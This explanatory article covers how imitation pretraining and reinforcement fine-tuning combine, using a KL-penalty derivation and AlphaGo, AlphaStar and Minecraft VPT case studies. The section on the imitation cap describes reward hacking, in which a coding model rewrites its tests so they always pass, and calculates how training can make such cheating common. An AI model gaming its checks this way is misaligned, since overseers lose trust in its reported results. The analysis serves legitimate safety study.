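# Reinforcement fine-tuning on top of imitation pretraining

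## How imitation and reinforcement learning are combined

Reinforcement fine-tuning on top of imitation pretraining trains AI systems in two stages. In the first, a neural network learns to copy recorded human behaviour, such as moves in a board game or sentences on the web. In the second, the network acts on its own, a reward function scores the results, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. The method has produced strong players of Go, StarCraft and Minecraft, and it now produces language models that solve hard problems in mathematics and programming.

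The method also matters for one safety argument, which holds that a system trained only to imitate people should be no more capable than people and behave no worse. Training with rewards could make it more capable than people or worse behaved, and understanding how requires knowing how both training stages work.

### Copying the demonstrators

A policy is the rule by which a system acts: for each situation, it gives a probability to each available action. The demonstrators are the people (or sometimes other models) whose recorded behaviour the system learns from. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrators' next action. For a recording of T steps, training minimises the loss

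L = Σₜ −log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

where o₁ to oₜ are the observations up to step t and aₜ is the action at that step. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, used this loss to train a Minecraft player from online videos. A term of the sum is small if the policy gave the demonstrator's action a high probability (−log 0.9 is about 0.11) and large if it gave that action a low one (−log 0.01 is about 4.6). Whether the action was any good does not enter into it.

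When the situations are few enough to list, cloning can be done by counting how often the demonstrators took each action. One version in *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) gives action a in situation s the probability (n(s,a) + 1) / (n(s) + A), where n counts occurrences in the recordings and A is the number of available actions. Suppose the demonstrators came to a fork 98 times and went left 88 times and right 10 times. The clone goes left with probability 0.89 and right with probability 0.11. If going right was a mistake, the clone makes it about as often as they did. Because of the added 1, an action that no demonstrator took still has a small probability.

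Pretraining on human text is behavior cloning. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. If we treat the text so far as the situation, the next token as the action and the writer as the demonstrator, the standard pretraining loss is the cloning loss. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows this with an explicit equation. The pretrained model, before any reinforcement learning, is called a base model.

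A policy trained by imitation can perform worse than the people it copies. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the loss measures errors in situations the demonstrators reached, but the policy's own actions can lead it to different ones. A small error puts it in a slightly unfamiliar situation, where another error is more likely. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that slowly drifts off the road. It is unsettled how fundamental this problem is. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* attributes the drift mainly to the practical difficulty of fitting the demonstrators' behaviour closely, not to a fundamental limit of next-token prediction.

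### Rewarding results

Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected reward, E[r], which is the reward averaged over everything that might happen when the policy acts. The reward might be 1 for a won game or for an answer that a checking program accepts. This objective doesn't refer to demonstrators, so it doesn't limit the policy to human-level performance. Training runs the policy many times and raises the probability of the actions in the attempts that earned more reward.

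Reinforcement learning is limited by exploration, because a policy can't learn from a reward it never reaches. One example is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero. As Murphy describes it, GRPO samples a group of answers to one problem, often about eight, and scores each by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. If all the answers are wrong, every score is zero and the problem has no influence on the training.

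Reinforcement learning that starts from a random policy may almost never find a reward. Collecting a log in Minecraft is an example. Baker and colleagues had their system play with mouse and keyboard at 20 actions per second. At that rate, a player already facing a tree must attack for 60 consecutive actions to get one log. A random policy that attacks half the time has a probability of (1/2)⁶⁰, or about one in 10¹⁸, of doing this on a given try. It would need an average of 3.7 billion years of continuous play to get its first log. A policy cloned from human players has learned from them to hold down the attack button, so it starts collecting rewards almost at once.

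Imitation helps the second stage mainly by putting rewards within reach. The policy it produces, from which reinforcement learning starts, is called the imitation prior. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* quantifies the benefit for simplified mathematical environments. In its bounds, the number of trials needed to find a near-optimal policy is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, so ten times as many demonstrations means roughly a tenth of the trials. The proof assumes that the demonstrators already act almost optimally, which leaves little room to surpass them, so it explains why the second stage can be fast but not how far it can improve on the demonstrators.

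### The KL penalty and its solution

Many systems do not maximise reward alone. They also pay a price for moving away from the imitation prior π₀:

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here y is a whole answer or course of action, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes π for diverging from π₀. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)), is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours values of y that are rare under π₀. The objective comes from control theory of the mid-2000s, and researchers adopted it for language models in 2019.

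There are two standard reasons for the penalty. First, when the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences, a policy trained without the penalty may exploit the model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The second reason applies even when the reward is perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that maximising reward alone favours a policy that gives all its probability to the single highest-scoring text and so is no longer a useful model of language.

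The best policy under this objective has an exact formula, and the derivation is short. Write the objective out as a sum:

J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) ]

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)) )

Now let Z be the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all y, and define

π⋆(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π⋆ gives

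J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π⋆. So π⋆ is the unique best policy. It is the imitation prior with the probability of each answer multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with π₀ as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

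### What the penalty allows

Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the prior succeeds with probability p. The best policy then succeeds with probability

p⋆ = p·e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p·e^(1/β))

a formula that appears both in Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, and in Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*. With β = 0.25, every success gets the weight e⁴, about 54.6. With β = 0.1 the weight is e¹⁰, about 22,000.

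| Success rate of the imitation prior | Best policy, β = 0.25 | Best policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.9996 |
| 0.001 | 0.052 | 0.96 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000055 | 0.022 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

When β is 0.25, the success probability in the 0.001 case rises only to 0.052 because the penalty for always succeeding would exceed the reward. A policy that always succeeds has a divergence of at least −log p from the prior, which is 6.9 for p = 0.001. Multiplying by β gives a penalty of at least 1.7, but success earns a reward of only 1. For p = 0.1 the same penalty is 0.58, so the reward justifies near-certain success.

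The success rate of zero in the last row stays zero under any β, but a true zero hardly ever occurs. Wu and colleagues note that a standard language model gives every possible text some probability, however tiny, so a success that never shows up in sampling is usually just very rare. If a model fails a problem 8,192 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.00037 (the upper end of a 95% confidence bound), and the formula with β = 0.25 would raise that to about 0.02. However, training can reinforce a success only after sampling one, so whether the policy ever reaches that rate depends on exploration.

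The formula also describes an ideal that a real network may be unable to represent. Dymetman built a toy case with 27 possible sequences, nine of them correct, and a model too simple to express π⋆. With a weak penalty (β = 0.05), the trained model was almost always right, but it gave 99.3% of its probability to one correct sequence and lost nearly all the variety of its prior.

Developers have two common ways around the bound that β sets. One is to reset the reference policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the penalty came to dominate long training runs and shrank the updates, so its developers periodically replaced π₀ with a recent snapshot of the trained policy. Each reset lets the policy move further from its original starting point. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives that i rounds of training, each run to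 its optimum, have the same solution as one round with the penalty β/i. At β = 0.25, a success rate of 0.001 becomes 0.052 after one round, 0.75 after two and 0.994 after three.

The other way is to drop the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, does this on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. With β = 0, every policy that always succeeds scores the same, whether or not it resembles the prior. The prior then influences training only as the starting point, which determines which successes the policy samples first.

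### Three ways to surpass the demonstrators

People conflate achievements of very different sizes when they claim that a system has surpassed its demonstrators. The smallest is beating the demonstrators' average. If one of ten demonstrators always solves a problem and the other nine never do, a clone of the whole group solves it 10% of the time. Fine-tuning with β = 0.25 raises that to 86%, which is far above the group's average but below the best demonstrator's 100%.

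A policy can outperform its best demonstrator without finding any new solutions. Suppose ten demonstrators can each solve a different tenth of the problems. A policy that learned from rewards whose method to use on each problem could outscore any of them, using only solutions that people had already produced. How good the policy is also depends on who the demonstrators were. A system that beats the best of a thousand casual players may still be much weaker than a professional.

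The largest achievement is to do something no human has done, such as playing a kind of move that experts had never considered or proving an open conjecture. An imitation prior does not rule this out, because long answers consist of many short steps. If a proof has 20 steps and the prior would choose each one half the time, it produces the whole proof about once in a million attempts, even if nobody has ever put those steps together. This case corresponds to the table row where a penalty of 0.25 leaves success at 0.000055. Reinforcement learning can make the proof routine with a weaker penalty, no penalty, or repeated resets, provided there are enough attempts to find the proof at least once.

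### The two parts of the imitation cap

The idea that imitation keeps a system at the human level, here called the imitation cap, combines two claims. The first, the ability cap, is that there is a limit to how capable an imitator can become. The second, the conduct limit, is that an imitator tends not to do what its demonstrators would never do.

Reinforcement learning can lead a model to exceed its demonstrators' ability without doing anything they would refuse to do, and the reverse can also happen. A Go program that finds a stronger move than any professional has exceeded human ability without any misconduct. A coding model that rewrites the tests meant to check its work so that they always pass is reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. Any competent programmer could rewrite the tests, so the model has shown no superhuman ability, but most of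 its demonstrators would refuse to do it.

An action may be rare under the imitation prior π₀ because people could not do it or because they would not. If the action earns reward, fine-tuning raises its probability by the same factor in either case, because π₀ contains only its probability and not the reason it is rare. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) states a related result that, under a KL penalty with a fixed reference, answers to a problem that earn equal reward keep their relative odds from the prior.

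That is reassuring for problems the model can already solve honestly. If the prior produces 999 honest solutions for every one that cheats the checker, so does the best policy. On hard problems, however, training can make cheating common even if it was rare in the imitator. Suppose the prior solves a problem honestly once in 10,000 attempts and cheats once in 100. With β = 0.25, the best policy cheats about 35% of the time and solves the problem honestly about 0.35% of the time, so the odds between the two are still 100 to 1. Some safety researchers have nonetheless looked to the KL penalty to keep a system's conduct close to that of people, but the penalty constrains conduct less as β gets smaller.

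## Go and StarCraft, 2016 to 2019

The AI company DeepMind used the two-stage method for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and later for AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II. Both games rank their human players, so the results show fairly exactly which demonstrators each system surpassed. The imitation stage mattered more in StarCraft than in Go. DeepMind later built a stronger Go program that used no human games, but a version of AlphaStar without human data was weaker than the easiest computer opponent that comes with StarCraft II.

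### AlphaGo's two policies

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more territory. DeepMind first trained a 13-layer neural network by behaviour cloning on about 30 million positions from the KGS Go Server, where people play online. The positions came from about 160,000 games played by strong amateurs and professionals, according to the lecture notes *AlphaGo*. The network predicted the human move in 57.0% of test positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system, according to a separate set of lecture slides, *AlphaGo* (McAllester, 2017).

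A copy of this network then went through reinforcement learning, playing whole games against earlier versions of itself with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After a win, training raised the probability of every move the policy had made in that game, good or bad, and after a loss it lowered them all. Bad moves turn up more often in lost games, so over many games their probability falls. The resulting policy won more than 80% of its games against the imitation policy. But on its own it played only about as well as a 3-dan amateur, who is a good club player but weaker than many of the people it had learned from.

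AlphaGo became far stronger by looking ahead. Before each move it simulated many possible continuations, and at each step of a simulation it picked the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

AlphaGo's successor kept this rule almost unchanged, and *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes it. Q is the average result of the simulations that tried the move, n is the number of those simulations, N is the number that passed through the position, and c is a constant. P is the probability a policy assigns to the move. The second term is a bonus that directs the search first to moves with a high P.

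DeepMind could take P from either the imitation policy or the reinforcement-trained policy, which was the stronger player. The forum essay *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer* points out that the final system used the imitation policy because it performed better in that role. This is probably because its choices were more varied. Strong players in the same position choose different good moves, so a policy cloned from them spreads its probability over several candidates. Reinforcement learning pushes a policy toward the single move that wins most often, which helps when the policy plays alone but can leave the search with too few alternatives.

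Suppose c is 1 in the formula and an untried move needs a bonus of 0.4 to compete with the current favourite. If the policy gives the move a probability of 0.1, the search tries it after 16 simulations. At a probability of 0.01 it takes 1,600 simulations, and at 0.001 it takes 160,000. A slightly overconfident policy can therefore keep the search from trying the best move.

DeepMind still used the reinforcement-trained policy to generate training data. It had the policy play against itself to produce 30 million positions with known winners, then trained a value network on them to estimate who was ahead. AlphaGo used the imitation policy to propose moves and the value network to help evaluate the resulting positions. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

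AlphaGo as a whole thus surpassed even the best of its demonstrators, although neither of its policies could have done so alone. Even if imitation limits a policy, it does not necessarily limit a system that uses that policy to guide a search.

### AlphaGo Zero

Silver and colleagues themselves wrote that human data "may impose a ceiling" on the ability of systems that learn from it. Their next program, AlphaGo Zero, used no human data and began with random play, knowing only the rules.

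AlphaGo Zero has one network, which outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. Training repeats the following steps.

1. The program plays against itself. For each move it runs 1,600 simulations with the current network and records how often the search visited each option. These visit counts, turned into probabilities, form an improved policy π.
2. When the game ends, the program records the winner as z = +1 or −1.
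3. Training adjusts the network to minimise (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing too large.

The second part of that formula has the same form as the behaviour-cloning loss, except that the search supplies the demonstrations. The search usually picks much stronger moves than the raw network, and it improves as the network does, so the network always has a somewhat better demonstrator to imitate. Imitation therefore puts no fixed limit on ability here.

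After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero played 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol and won them all. That score overstates how much the program gained by avoiding human data, because DeepMind had also improved the network. In a separate test on identical training games, a newer type of network added over 600 points on the Elo scale, and merging the policy and value networks added about another 600. (Elo is a rating system in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. On the scale used here, a gap of 200 points means winning about 75% of the time.)

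Two other comparisons are more informative. In the first, Silver and colleagues trained a network identical to AlphaGo Zero's to imitate human games from the KGS server. The imitation network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. Because the imitation network had no reinforcement learning, this shows only that self-play beats imitation alone.

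The second comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which used the same network design and reinforcement learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. After 40 days of training, a larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. The match shows that a Go program could become the strongest in the world without human games. It doesn't prove that the human games held Master back, because Master also kept some hand-designed inputs from earlier versions. AlphaZero later reached a superhuman level through self-play in Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi.

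AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human corner sequences, then shifted toward variations that professionals had not known. It learned ladders, a simple kind of chase across the board, only late in training, although human beginners learn them early.

Go is unusually well suited to learning without demonstrators. The training program stopped any game after 722 moves and scored the board, so even two players moving at random produced a winner. Because every game gave a reward, exploration, the main problem that an imitation prior solves, was not much of an obstacle. The program also had the exact rules and could simulate the consequences of any move.

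### StarCraft without demonstrators

StarCraft II lacks these advantages. Two players gather resources, construct buildings and armies, and fight in real time, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. A player wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and the result came only at the end of a game, after around ten minutes and thousands of actions.

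Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) used reinforcement learning from scratch to train several networks to play *StarCraft II* against the easiest built-in opponent, and none learned to win a single game. With wins, draws and losses as the reward, the most successful network learned to force a draw by lifting its buildings into the air and keeping them out of the enemy's range until the 30-minute limit. When the researchers rewarded the game's running score instead, most networks learned to leave their workers mining and build nothing.

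The networks in those experiments were small and the training was short by later standards, but DeepMind still saw exploration as the obstacle. Its October 2019 blog post *AlphaStar* says there is almost no chance of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge, even with a strong self-play system. For example, a player who has mastered ground units and switches to aircraft without knowing how to use them will at first lose more often. Trial and error is very unlikely to find the thousands of correct steps needed for the switch to succeed.

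### How DeepMind trained AlphaStar

AlphaStar's training began with 971,000 recorded games by players with a matchmaking rating (MMR) above 3,500. MMR is StarCraft's version of Elo, and a rating above 3,500 put a player in the top 22%. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) trained one policy for each of the game's three races, Protoss, Terran and Zerg. At every step, the policy received what the player could see and learned to predict the player's next action.

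The policy also received a summary of the player's strategy, which the researchers call z. It lists the first 20 buildings and units the player constructed, in order, along with the kinds of units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. With z as an input, one network could learn many styles of play and produce a particular one when given the matching z. The researchers left z blank in 10% of cases so that the policy also learned to play without a specified strategy.

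A second round of imitation then used 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200. This raised the Protoss policy's win rate against a strong built-in opponent from 87% to 96%. Selecting only wins added some information about results, but the policy was still only learning to copy recorded actions.

Reinforcement learning then started from these imitation policies. The agents played each other and received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A second network output estimated the expected result at each point in a game, and training made actions more likely when things turned out better than that estimate. A KL penalty kept each agent's action probabilities close to those of the imitation policy throughout training.

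To stop the agents from settling on a few strategies, the researchers often drew a z, a summary of a player's strategy, from a human game and gave the agent pseudo-rewards for following it. One measured how many changes would turn the agent's build order into the human one. Another compared the units and buildings that appeared in the two games. Each was active a quarter of the time. An agent that was still weak at an air strategy could therefore be rewarded for using it even when it lost, which gave it time to improve. In other games the agent had no z and chose its own strategy, as it did later when it played against people.

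The last ingredient was the choice of opponents. An agent that only plays its current self can go round in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors: it learns to beat one strategy, then the answer to that strategy, and eventually returns to where it began. DeepMind's solution was a league containing frozen copies of past agents, with three kinds of learner:

- Main agents, one per race, tried to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against the league's past players. The rest went to opponents they had forgotten how to beat.
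- Main exploiters, also one per race, played to find weaknesses in the main agents.
- League exploiters, two per race, looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

When a main agent played past opponents, it mostly faced the ones it had trouble beating. If it beat an opponent with probability x, the chance of a rematch was proportional to (1 − x)^p, where the designers chose the positive exponent p. With p = 2, an opponent the agent beat half the time came up 25 times as often as one it beat 90% of the time.

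Main exploiters restarted from the imitation policy each time the league added a copy of them, and league exploiters did so a quarter of the time. AlphaStar thus repeatedly used human play as a starting point from which new strategies could develop. The league trained for 44 days and accumulated almost 900 players.

### Which players AlphaStar surpassed

DeepMind tested the agents on Battle.net, StarCraft's official online service, against people who had agreed to take part but didn't know when they were facing AlphaStar. The imitation policies played 30 games per race. Agents from an earlier stage of training than the final ones played 60 games per race, and the final agents were rated after another 30 per race.

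| Race | MMR after imitation only | MMR of the final agent | Players rated below the final agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 | 99.76% |

The imitation policies had an average rating of 3,699, which put them in the top 16% of players. They had copied players rated above 3,500, the top 22%, so they were rated higher than only about a quarter of the players they had copied. The Zerg policy was 44 points above the 3,500 minimum.

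The policies were even further below the top players whose winning games they copied in the second round of imitation. Those players had ratings of at least 6,200. Under Battle.net's statistical model, a 400-point advantage means winning about 76% of games, and a player rated 6,200 would lose to the average imitation policy in about five games out of a million.

There aren't enough games by the best players to train a network well on those alone. Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) tested this in *AlphaStar Unplugged* with an improved version of the network. Trained on about 2.8 million recordings from players rated above 3,500, it beat a built-in opponent 84% of the time. When they used only the 65,000 recordings from players rated above 6,000, the win rate fell to 65%. The best result, 89%, came from training on all the recordings first and then on wins by top players, as AlphaStar had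 done. The weaker players' games helped because they covered many more situations.

Reinforcement learning raised the three agents' ratings by between 2,100 and 2,700 points and brought them all to Grandmaster level, the game's highest league. Their percentile ranks imply that, of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server, about 60 were rated above the Protoss agent and 220 above the Zerg agent. AI safety writers later disputed what this improvement implies for language models.

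AlphaStar surpassed nearly all of its demonstrators, but not the best. The Terran and Zerg agents had lower ratings than anyone whose games were used in the second round of imitation. The Protoss agent was 75 points above the cutoff for that group, so it had probably passed some of its members. Vinyals and colleagues also estimated the rating of Dario Wünsch, a professional known as TLO who worked on the project, at 6,334. By the Battle.net model, TLO would win about 54% of games against the Protoss agent and 81% against the Zerg agent.

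The ratings may slightly overstate AlphaStar's strength. It played anonymously, so its opponents had no chance to study it, and the researchers acknowledge that the test did not measure how well it would perform against someone who played it repeatedly. Grzegorz Komincz, a top professional known as MaNa, could still spot some of its weaknesses.

DeepMind's blog post *AlphaStar* (January 2019) reports that an earlier version beat two professionals, TLO and then MaNa, five games to none each in December 2018. The conditions favored the program. It played a single race on a single map, TLO was not using his usual race, and the program could see everything its units could see without moving a camera. A prototype that had to move the camera, trained for only seven days, lost an exhibition game to MaNa. The December matches therefore don't establish that AlphaStar could beat the best demonstrators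 on equal terms.

AlphaStar seemed to find strategies that the human players it imitated had not. TLO said after the December match that it had shown ideas he had not thought of, and Diego Schwimer, another professional, called the final version's play "unimaginably unusual". These are impressions from players who were helping DeepMind, not measurements. But they suggest that a system can be original without being stronger than the best humans, and that AlphaStar did so despite a KL penalty toward human play.

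### What the human data contributed

Vinyals and colleagues also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see how much each matters. They trained agents with different amounts of human data and gave each an Elo rating based on about 11,000 games. On this scale, a program that never acts is rated 0, the "very easy" built-in opponent 418 and the "elite" one 603.

| Use of human data | Test Elo |
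|---|---|
| None: reinforcement learning from a random start | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the strategy summary z | 1,540 |

In AlphaStar's ablations, reinforcement learning without human data produced an agent weaker than StarCraft II's very easy built-in opponent. Starting from the imitation policy produced a much stronger agent, but it was only 84 Elo points stronger than imitation alone. Most of the further improvement came from continuing to use human data during reinforcement learning. A KL penalty for diverging from the imitation policy added 380 points, and conditioning the agent on z, a summary of a human player's strategy, added another 140.

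Staying close to human play should reduce reward somewhat, but in StarCraft the penalty also kept a wide range of human strategies in play, which gave the agent more to improve on and more experience of what it might face. Without the penalty, an agent could abandon a strategy before learning to use it well, and then lose to opponents who used it. The table adds the components in one fixed order, however, so the penalty's contribution could differ from 380 points in other setups.

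The 149 is also limited evidence because it comes from a simplified setup with one map, Protoss against Protoss, and no exploiters. Each run lasted 10¹⁰ steps, which takes a little over two days at the 50,000 steps per second that Vinyals and colleagues report for their system. The full league trained for 44 days. The agents used for testing had started from human play, which may have favoured agents with similar experience. These limits don't make the result against the very easy opponent look much better, but more computing power or a better method of exploration might have changed it. The experiment shows that AlphaStar's method needed human data at this scale, but it doesn't show that StarCraft can't be learned without it.

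Human data got the agent to a point where it could learn from playing, and training against exploiters, which this experiment left out, improved it further. In the same simplified setting, adding main exploiters raised the main agent's Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

Mathieu and colleagues tried offline reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm learns from the recorded actions and results of human games but can't play games of its own to try anything new. On another Elo scale, where a built-in opponent has 1,000, their policy with both rounds of imitation scored 1,485, and their best agent that also learned from results scored 1,578. The original AlphaStar gained far more, going from 1,545 after imitation to 2,968 after reinforcement learning in the league, but it used several orders of magnitude more computing power than the offline agents.

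The offline agents struggled partly because nothing corrected their mistakes. In one experiment, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the human data. In another, the policy collapsed onto a few actions whose value it had overestimated. An agent that plays its own games would try those actions, lose, and correct its estimates. Knowing which human games were won helped a little, but most of AlphaStar's advantage over the humans it had imitated came from playing its own games.

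### Human habits and superhuman controls

DeepMind wanted AlphaStar to win through good decisions, so it limited how fast the final version could act and made it use a camera view. AlphaStar could still do some things that people can't easily do, such as target places outside the camera view precisely and select any group of units wherever they were. Vinyals and colleagues write that in practice the agent did not seem to exploit these abilities "because of the human prior".

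This is an early claim of a conduct limit, because the system had learned from people who never used such abilities, and it didn't start using them when reinforcement learning rewarded it for winning. The evidence is thin, though. The researchers cite TLO, a co-author, who found the agent's control excellent but not beyond what a human could theoretically achieve. They did not compare how often agents trained with and without human data used the extra abilities.

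Those abilities may also have been of little use. In the simplified setup, doubling the limit on AlphaStar's actions per minute lowered its Elo from 1,540 to 1,411, and removing the limit lowered it to 1,392. The researchers suspect that the faster agents spent their training on fine control of units and learned fewer strategies. If greater speed didn't help, more precise targeting might not have helped either, and an agent with no human habits might not have used it either.

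The version of AlphaStar that beat TLO and MaNa averaged a modest 280 or so actions per minute, which DeepMind attributed partly to its having learned from human replays. But DeepMind later corrected its blog post to say that the agent's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either professional's. For the final version, DeepMind tightened the speed limits and, rather than rely on the human prior, enforced them with a separate layer of software that allowed at most 22 actions in any five seconds.

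## Minecraft learned from online video, 2022

AlphaGo and AlphaStar could copy people because game servers had stored every move and command. Most of what people do on computers leaves no such record. The web holds a huge amount of video of people playing games and using software, but it doesn't show which keys they pressed, and behaviour cloning needs those actions. Baker and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found a way to recover the actions and tested it on Minecraft. Their method, Video PreTraining (VPT), produced a weak imitator. Reinforcement learning then turned it into an agent that made iron tools more often than human players did in the same time, though it made the hardest item much less often than they did.

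Minecraft puts the player in a randomly generated world of blocks with no fixed goal. Players usually progress by making better tools, each of which gives access to the material for the next. They use wood to make a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, which can mine stone. A stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, which players smelt into ingots in a furnace and use to make an iron pickaxe, which can mine diamonds. A diamond pickaxe takes three diamonds and two sticks. VPT's only input was the screen image, much as it is for human players, and it had to drag items around the crafting menus with the mouse.

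### Recovering the missing key presses

The researchers first paid contractors to play Minecraft with software that recorded the screen and the inputs. They used 1,962 hours of this play to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers from video which action the player took at each frame. It processes 128 frames at a time, a little over six seconds, including frames from after the action.

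The inverse dynamics model has a much easier task than a policy because it can see future frames. If the view swings left between two frames, the player must have moved the mouse left. A policy has to predict that movement before it happens, which means guessing what the player wants to do. On recordings held back from training, the inverse dynamics model got 90.6% of key presses right and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movements. It needed about a hundredth as much data as a policy cloned from the same recordings.

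The researchers then collected about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web. They filtered out other game modes and footage with overlays such as the player's face, which left about 70,000 hours. They used the inverse dynamics model to label this video with predicted actions, then trained a policy on the labels by behaviour cloning. This policy, which they call the foundation model, had half a billion parameters and took nine days to train on 720 graphics processors.

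The recorded play behind these results cost around $40,000. Policies crafted about as much when their training labels came from a model trained on only 100 hours of play, which cost about $2,000. A small amount of recorded play was therefore enough to make a very large amount of unlabelled video usable for imitation.

### What imitation alone could do

The foundation model learned to chop down trees, turn logs into planks and make crafting tables. It also swam, hunted animals, took items from chests in villages, and climbed by jumping and placing blocks under itself. But it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, while the contractors averaged 5.44, and it never made a wooden pickaxe.

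Part of this gap reflects the policy's lack of a goal more than its level of skill. People in Minecraft videos build, explore and fight as well as craft, and the policy copied the whole mixture. It had no input for telling it what to make. Cloning also made early versions of the policy idle too often. They often did nothing in more than 95% of frames, compared with about 35% for people, so the researchers had to delete idle frames from the data.

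Further imitation on narrower data helped. The researchers tried two sets:

- About 3,000 hours from the web videos, showing the first five minutes of a new game. The resulting early-game model made 2.5 times as many crafting tables as the foundation model and 6.1 times as many planks, but showed no new skills.
- About 420 hours of contractors building a simple house. This model made 213 times as many crafting tables. A player needs only one or two, so the count says little about skill, but the model also began to make wooden and stone tools.

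How well a model plays after imitation pretraining can badly understate what it contributes to later training. The foundation model's crafting rate stopped improving a third of the way through pretraining, yet later checkpoints kept doing better after fine-tuning on the house-building data. A 71-million-parameter model also played better than the half-billion-parameter one straight after pretraining, but worse once both had the same fine-tuning.

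### Rewarding each item

In the reinforcement stage, the goal was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new world. The researchers used a smaller model, with about 248 million parameters, and ran about 1.3 million episodes, or roughly 25 years of play.

The agent would almost never have earned a reward given only for the final diamond pickaxe, so it earned points for each item along the way. Each log was worth 1/8 of a point, up to eight logs. A crafting table was worth 1 point, an iron pickaxe 4, each diamond 8/3 and a diamond pickaxe 8. The items before diamonds were worth 24 points in total. The later rewards were still far apart, since people often take more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe.

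The rewards could also mislead the agent. It can collect stone fastest by digging straight down as soon as it has a wooden pickaxe, leaving the crafting table behind. But it needs a crafting table again to make the stone pickaxe, so it does better to pick the table up first, although this takes a few seconds.

Baker and colleagues compared four training runs:

| Starting policy | KL penalty | Average reward | Furthest progress |
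|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | Almost 0 | Occasional sticks from breaking leaves |
| Foundation model | Yes | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces |
| Early-game model | Yes | 25 | Diamond pickaxe, in 2.5% of episodes |
| Early-game model | No | 4 at most | Crafting tables |

The random policy never learned to collect logs reliably, as expected, since a single log takes 60 attack actions in a row. The early-game model with the penalty learned to make iron pickaxes in more than 80% of episodes, although the imitation policy it started from could not make even a wooden one.

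### Skills lost before they pay off

Without the KL penalty, the same early-game model learned to obtain no items beyond the four it could already get: logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. Its progress stalled after about 100,000 episodes. The researchers attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills while it learns something else.

The foundation model never smelted iron while playing, because it never had the ore and a furnace together. But it had trained on videos of people using furnaces, so it may have had some latent ability to smelt. Reinforcement learning begins by rewarding the agent for logs and planks. Each update changes weights that the network also uses for other skills, and the agent gets no reward for keeping a skill it has had no chance to use. By the time it has ore and a furnace, it may have lost the ability to smelt.

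The penalty counteracts this by keeping the agent close to the imitation policy, as in AlphaStar. VPT used KL(π₀ ‖ π), the reverse of the KL(π ‖ π₀) in the formula given earlier. This version becomes very large when the new policy stops doing something that the old one did regularly, which is the failure the researchers wanted to prevent.

The penalty also weakened over time, because one that stayed high kept the agent from pursuing the reward and a low one failed to protect its skills. The researchers started the coefficient at 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after each of about 4,000 rounds of training, which brought it down to roughly 0.027. They intended human play to guide the agent early on without restricting what it eventually did.

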